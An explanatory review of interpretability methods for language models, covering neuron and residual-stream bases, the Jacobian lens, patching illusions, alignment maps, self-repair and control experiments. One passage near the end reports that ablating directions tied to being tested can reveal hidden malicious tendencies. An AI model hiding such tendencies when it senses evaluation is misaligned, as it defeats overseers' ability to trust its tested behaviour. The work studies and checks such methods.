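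Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read these contributions and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

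The 1 per cent figure describes neurons' outputs, so it's compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. It also depends on the lens, which has vectors only for single tokens. If a neuron added both "John" and something that no single token names, the lens might show only "John".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work, choosing them by their activating texts, descriptions and J-lens readouts, without training anything. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

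Other researchers are more doubtful about the general claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the most capable models work. This may be consistent with Cammarata's figure, because naming most neurons would not explain how they interact. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters praises the Goodfire work but points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tests on ordinary text may not show whether neuron descriptions remain accurate in those situations.

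### Reading connections from the weights

In principle, the weights show how neurons interact. If one neuron writes the vector w to the residual stream and a later neuron reads from the stream with the vector r, the strength of the direct connection between them is r·w, ignoring normalisation. The same calculation works for dictionary features, where the products are called *virtual weights*.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why these numbers can mislead. The stream has few dimensions compared with the number of components that use it, so some components have large virtual weights between them even though they never act together on real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connected pairs of features were never active together across millions of tokens. Virtual weights that don't help the model, or even harm it, are called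 *interference weights*.

A rough calculation shows how large this interference can be. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, two unrelated unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/64. If 100,000 unrelated neurons are all active with strength 1, their random contributions to a later neuron add up to about √100,000/64, or 4.9, whereas a single neuron that writes exactly in the direction the later neuron reads contributes only 1. If only 1 per cent of the unrelated neurons are active, their total falls to about 0.5. A model can therefore work well despite many interfering connections if few neurons are strongly active at once, but someone who reads only the weights sees all the connections, whether or not the model ever uses them.

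### How the weights treat J-lens vectors

One way around this problem is to measure how strongly a layer responds to many different directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues fed individual unit vectors into the next layer's MLP and measured the length of the output. They defined the *gain* as this length divided by the median for random directions, so a gain of 1 means the MLP responds as strongly as it does to a typical random direction.

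The gain for J-lens vectors was close to 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, where the lens gives coherent readouts, and fell again near the end. The gain for the output vectors of individual neurons stayed close to 1 throughout.

J-lens vectors have an advantage in this test because they come from the derivatives of the later layers, including the MLP in question, and so give more weight to directions that those layers amplify. A neuron's output vector lacks this advantage because it describes what the neuron writes, not what the next layer responds to. Random mixtures of the top singular vectors of J_ℓ would be a stricter control because they share the advantage but don't correspond to any token.

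SAE features provide a fairer comparison, since their training doesn't use derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues ranked the features by the kurtosis of their lens scores, which is high when the lens maps a feature onto a few words. This ranking doesn't directly favour features with a high gain, because multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the kurtosis unchanged. The top 1 per cent of features had the highest gain, while the gain of the bottom half stayed near 1. In the earlier middle layers, the top features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses, perhaps because each vector has to correspond to a single token.

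#### Relay heads

Some attention heads may specialise in copying J-lens directions from one position to another. A head multiplies whatever it copies by a fixed matrix, W_OV. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly this matrix amplifies each J-lens vector and whether the result still resembles that vector more than any other in the set. If the transformed "spider" vector is closest to "spider", it scores 1, and if three other vectors are closer, it scores ¼. They subtracted the score for random directions, so a head that copies everything would get no credit.

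They selected the top 1 per cent of middle-layer heads on the two measures together and called them *broadcast heads*. They then repeated the selection for other populations, including neuron outputs, SAE features and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. The rotation preserves all the lengths and angles within the set but changes how the set lines up with the weights. The best heads for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the best heads for any other population, including the rotated copy. The result therefore depends on how these particular directions line up with the weights, and the lengths and angles within the set don't explain it.

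To test what the broadcast heads do when the model runs, the researchers removed them and compared the 25 highest-ranked words in the J-lens readout before and after. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the words remained, compared with 86 per cent after removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for the random heads.

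The effect was much larger when the model had to name a concept that the researchers had inserted into its activations. Its success rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while removing random heads caused no drop. Random heads may carry less information overall, so heads that add equally large vectors to the stream would be a better control. Even so, general damage does not easily explain why the effect was large on this task but small on ordinary prediction.

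### Why neurons and stream directions give different answers

Neurons and residual-stream directions measure different things. If neuron i has activation a_i and output vector w_i, the stream's component along a direction v is, apart from bias terms,

v·h = v·h₀ + Σ a_i(v·w_i) + contributions from attention

A neuron supplies one term of this sum, whereas the direction measures the total.

Subject–verb agreement shows the difference. Schiffman found a single direction in each of six models, including Llama-3.1 8B, that was enough to control the choice of verb. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for a similar task in Llama-3.1 8B. Both results can be right. If 200 neurons each added 0.05 along the direction for grammatical number, the total would be 10. Removing one neuron would lower the total to 9.95 and probably leave the verb unchanged, while removing the direction would remove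 all 200 contributions.

A direction is therefore better for testing what would happen if the model had "ant" in place of "spider", because one swap changes the total regardless of which components contributed to it. But a successful swap doesn't identify the components that computed the concept. An analysis of individual neurons can, though its list of components is longer when many neurons contribute to the same fact. It also can't cover the whole calculation, because an attention head can copy "Texas" from one position to another without using any neuron.

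## Controls and counterexamples: how a causal test can mislead

An intervention can change a model's answer exactly as predicted and still work through a direction the model does not normally use. This can happen even with only two coordinates.

### The patching illusion

Suppose a layer's activation is (−1, 0) on one input and (1, 0) on another, and the later layers respond only to the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but never varies. Now patch the first input's activation along v = (1, 1)/√2, using the second input as the source:

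1. The dot products with v are −1/√2 for the first input and 1/√2 for the second, a difference of √2.
2. Adding √2·v = (1, 1) to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).
3. The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes.

Patching either coordinate alone leaves the output unchanged, because the first has no effect on it and the second is 0 on both inputs. Patching the whole vector gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the output either. The patch along v changes the output only because v combines the first coordinate, which differs between the inputs, with the second, which affects the output.

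Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the first coordinate *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*. They built a tiny network in which such a patch gives perfect results. For an input x, its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network copies x to the output through h₃. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. Both patches would score 100 per cent on an interchange test, although the second works through h₂, which is zero on every real input.

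They then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had traced this signal from attention heads in layers 7 and 8 to heads in layers 9 to 11, and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. The researchers nevertheless used DAS to search that MLP's 3,072 neurons for a direction representing name order. The MLP has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space are disconnected.

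| what they patched | reduction in the correct name's lead | answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
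| same, without its disconnected part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the correct name's lead, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger such direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the direction does not depend on anything the layer has learned. They expect similar directions in many MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

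The directions in the stream did much better. One was the gradient of the later heads' attention scores, which had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction. This is encouraging for gradient methods, but the test was easy for the gradient to pass. The later components together respond to every direction in the stream, so the researchers counted a direction as connected if three particular heads responded to it. The gradient came from those same heads, so it lay almost entirely within the connected part. Activations for the two name orders were also clearly separated along the gradient, which is more informative.

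### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that changing 4 per cent of answers is a failure to find the variable. In their own run, a direction in the residual stream reached an interchange accuracy of 70 per cent. They also point out that the correct name's lead in logits can change by a large fraction when nothing important has changed. If the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a signal, so three contributions of this size could together change the answer. Both points seem fair. The MLP direction could mislead someone who ranked components by their effect on the logits, but not someone who reported only changed answers.

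The reply's main technical argument is that the test for illusions also rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ appears to be mostly an illusion. Rescaling the vector to length 1 raises the output to 5, but it does the same for the illusory direction, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The test therefore can't identify the genuine direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

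In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found illusory directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. This tests only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions would pass. The name-order experiment avoided this problem by evaluating directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

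The two groups still disagree about what should count as an illusion. Wu and colleagues think these directions reflect the geometry of the model's representations. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the illusory direction and h₃ is artificial in the tiny network, because rotating the hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of h₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, so the case for an illusion depends on treating these as separate parts of the model.

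### Whether Jacobian directions are exposed

A method that uses only derivatives can select a dormant direction. In the first example, the top eigenvector of the gradient second-moment matrix is (0, 1), although activations never vary along it. Anthropic emphasises in its summary of the J-lens research that J-space patterns affect performance despite their small magnitude. We would also see a large effect from a small component if an intervention activated a dormant direction, so this result does not by itself rule out that explanation.

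However, the illusion also requires a disconnected part, and a gradient computed on the prompt being tested has none, at least for small changes. In the example, patching along (0, 1) transfers nothing because the activations don't vary in that direction. LIB drops directions without variance, and ACE multiplies gradients by the covariance of the activations, so both would discard (0, 1).

Averaging over contexts weakens this protection. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate in half the contexts and only to the second in the rest. The average gradient is (½, ½), which points along (1, 1)/√2. In a context where only the second coordinate matters, patching along this direction produces the illusion described above. A J-lens vector is an average of this kind, so one part of it could make a concept readable on a given prompt while a different part changes the answer. Repeating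 the intervention with the gradient for that prompt instead of the average would test this directly.

Some of the controls in the J-lens experiments bear on this problem. Ablating the most active J-lens directions nearly eliminated correct answers to two-step questions, but removing a direction's variation would have no effect if the direction never varied. Clamping the J-space coordinates blocked most of the remainder's effect, which would not have happened if those coordinates had stayed constant. The arithmetic test based on average activations is also relevant because it found the same depths without using derivatives.

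Other controls are less useful here. Random directions of equal size help rule out general damage, but they don't rule out a dormant direction, which can push the model towards the expected answer even though random directions rarely do. Comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer tests for a separate problem, whether one vector contains some of the other.

### When the alignment map does the computing

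Non-linear alignment maps can find variables that the rotations in DAS miss. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a map with no limits can perfectly match a network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, which makes the test meaningless.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for the network that adds three numbers first computes b + c, which the network never does. If every input gives a different hidden state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the hidden state and write b + c into one coordinate. With (1, 2, 4) as the base and (5, 3, 1) as the source, patching sets that coordinate to 3 + 1 = 4, and the algorithm's answer is 1 + 4 = 5. The inverse map then only has to produce some hidden state for which the network outputs 5. The test can therefore succeed because of what the map computes,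 so its success is not evidence of how the network adds.

The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always give different hidden states and that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has enough layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be learned, using reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. On the hierarchical equality task from the original DAS experiments, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first. Non-linear maps, however, scored nearly perfectly in every layer for the two algorithms that compute an equality. They still reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy in untrained networks. On indirect object identification, they reached 100 per cent in randomly initialised Pythia models.

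Linear maps were more informative than an eight-layer non-linear map. The non-linear map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, even before the 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

This gives some support to linear bases but doesn't prove that the model's variables are linear. The researchers say they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a rotation can supply part of the solution. This problem mainly affects methods that train on the expected answers, as DAS does. PCA, LIB and the Jacobian lens avoid it, but they could miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly.

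The most important reply comes from the paper itself, whose theorem shows that a perfect map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When the training and test prompts used different names, the learned non-linear map scored poorly. Wu and colleagues had similarly argued that researchers should train DAS on many examples and evaluate it on others. Testing on new prompts therefore provides some protection, but it does not settle how complex a map can be before its success stops being informative.

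### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching can create unnatural activations even when every patched value comes from a real input. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. With enough pairs, some patches will land outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the patched axes. So how often a patch leaves the natural range depends partly on the basis.

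In tests, mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS all moved activations away from their natural distribution. The results can still be correct when this happens. In the tiny copying network, patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces because h₁ and h₃ are always equal. But h₁ has no effect on the output, so the mismatch is harmless. The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), and the unnatural value of h₂ does affect the output.

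Another of their examples shows that adding the average difference between two classes can give the right answer for the wrong reason. A small network with three ReLU units classifies an input as A if their sum is above zero.

| activation | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first kind of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| second kind of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| either kind of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
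| first kind of B, plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second kind of B, plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| average of the two kinds of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention turns both kinds of B into A, but for the first kind it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The last row shows a risk of replacing an activation with an average, since the network does not classify the average A as an A. Grant and colleagues also extend the network so that the same intervention leads to class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. Someone testing only a narrow set of prompts could easily miss this.

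Adding a training penalty to DAS can keep patched activations closer to natural ones. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance from the natural distribution without lowering interchange accuracy. In synthetic tests with ten classes, alignments that produced less natural activations transferred less well to unfamiliar classes (R² = 0.73).

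Coordinate swaps and ablations carry the same risk, which matters most when researchers draw conclusions about safety. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that ablating J-lens directions related to being tested, such as "fake" and "fictional", can reveal hidden malicious tendencies. It would help to know how closely the altered activations resemble those the model has when it represents a scenario as real.

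### Apparent self-repair

Removing a component often does less damage than expected because later components seem to compensate, an effect known as *self-repair*. A necessity test will then underestimate the component's importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this compensation is not a response to damage.

Suppose an early component adds 3 to the correct answer's lead and a later one always subtracts a third of that contribution. The lead is 3 − 1 = 2. Removing the early component reduces the later one's subtraction to zero, so the lead falls by 2 instead of 3. The later component's rule is the same before and after the removal, even though the smaller drop makes it look as if that component has compensated for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such components *counterweights*.

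They tested this explanation on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied this signal on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. The contributions of later components changed roughly in proportion to the signal. If these components switched on only after damage, their contributions should have stayed flat and then risen. Of 81 later directions, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two others (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). In GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect objects, seven of the ten heads tested fitted this pattern, and all seven opposed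 the signal.

The same scale shows why setting an activation to zero is hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false statement, it corresponds to λ = +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. The same ablation would therefore weaken the model's judgment of the true statement and strengthen its judgment of the false one.

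Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The linear relationships also hold only between the two natural values. An earlier study concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause, and evidence from one task and one circuit is not enough to overturn that conclusion. But standing counterweights plausibly explain at least some failed necessity tests, and varying the signal in steps can reveal them where a single ablation cannot.

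### Interpretable features in random networks

A basis can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Some versions were entirely random, while another kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent input vector.

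For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features from the texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in small models.

In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, as we would expect if they became more abstract, while in randomised models they mostly kept responding to only one or a few tokens. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and an autoencoder can find it. High scores may therefore reflect regularities in the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute.

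Tests based on intermediate concepts are less vulnerable to this, because an untrained network cannot derive "spider" from a description of its web. Running a method on a randomised network is still a useful check, especially if the method trains on the expected answers.

### Controls for a sound test

The choice of control can greatly change how large an effect looks. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, studied directions that vary when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. In nine models, ablating the coordinates that varied most between paraphrases changed the output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as ablating other coordinates matched for variability. In a related test, removing whole directions had 17.8 to 398 times the effect of removing random subspaces. The tests differ in other ways, but the weaker control in the second probably explains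 part of its larger ratios.

A sound test of a basis needs at least the following:

1. *Matched size and rank.* The control should change the same number of dimensions and move the activation equally far. For ablations, it should also remove a similar amount of variance.
2. *Random and rotated directions.* Random directions show how much damage any change of that size causes. Rotating the whole set together, as in the comparison of broadcast heads, tests whether its alignment with the model matters.
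3. *Held-out prompts.* These should use new names, templates and values, including contexts where the answer should not change. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfitted when its training prompts contained only a few names.
4. *Natural values.* Researchers should take replacement values from real inputs where possible and report how far the altered activations lie from natural ones. If patching a subspace has an effect but patching the whole component does not, the subspace needs further investigation.
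5. *An untrained network.* If the method does equally well there, its score is not evidence of a learned computation.
6. *Sufficiency and necessity.* As in Schiffman's tests of ACE, researchers should both keep only the chosen coordinates and remove them, preferably at several strengths in case counterweights hide part of the effect.

Even the last two tests together would not detect the original illusion. In the copying network, suppose the inputs are −1 and 1, so the average activation is zero. For the input 1, keeping only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (½, ½, 0), and the output is still 1. Removing that component gives (½, −½, 1), and the output is 0, so the illusory direction passes both tests perfectly. The illusion can be detected by checking h₂, which is ½ or −½ during the tests but zero on every real input.
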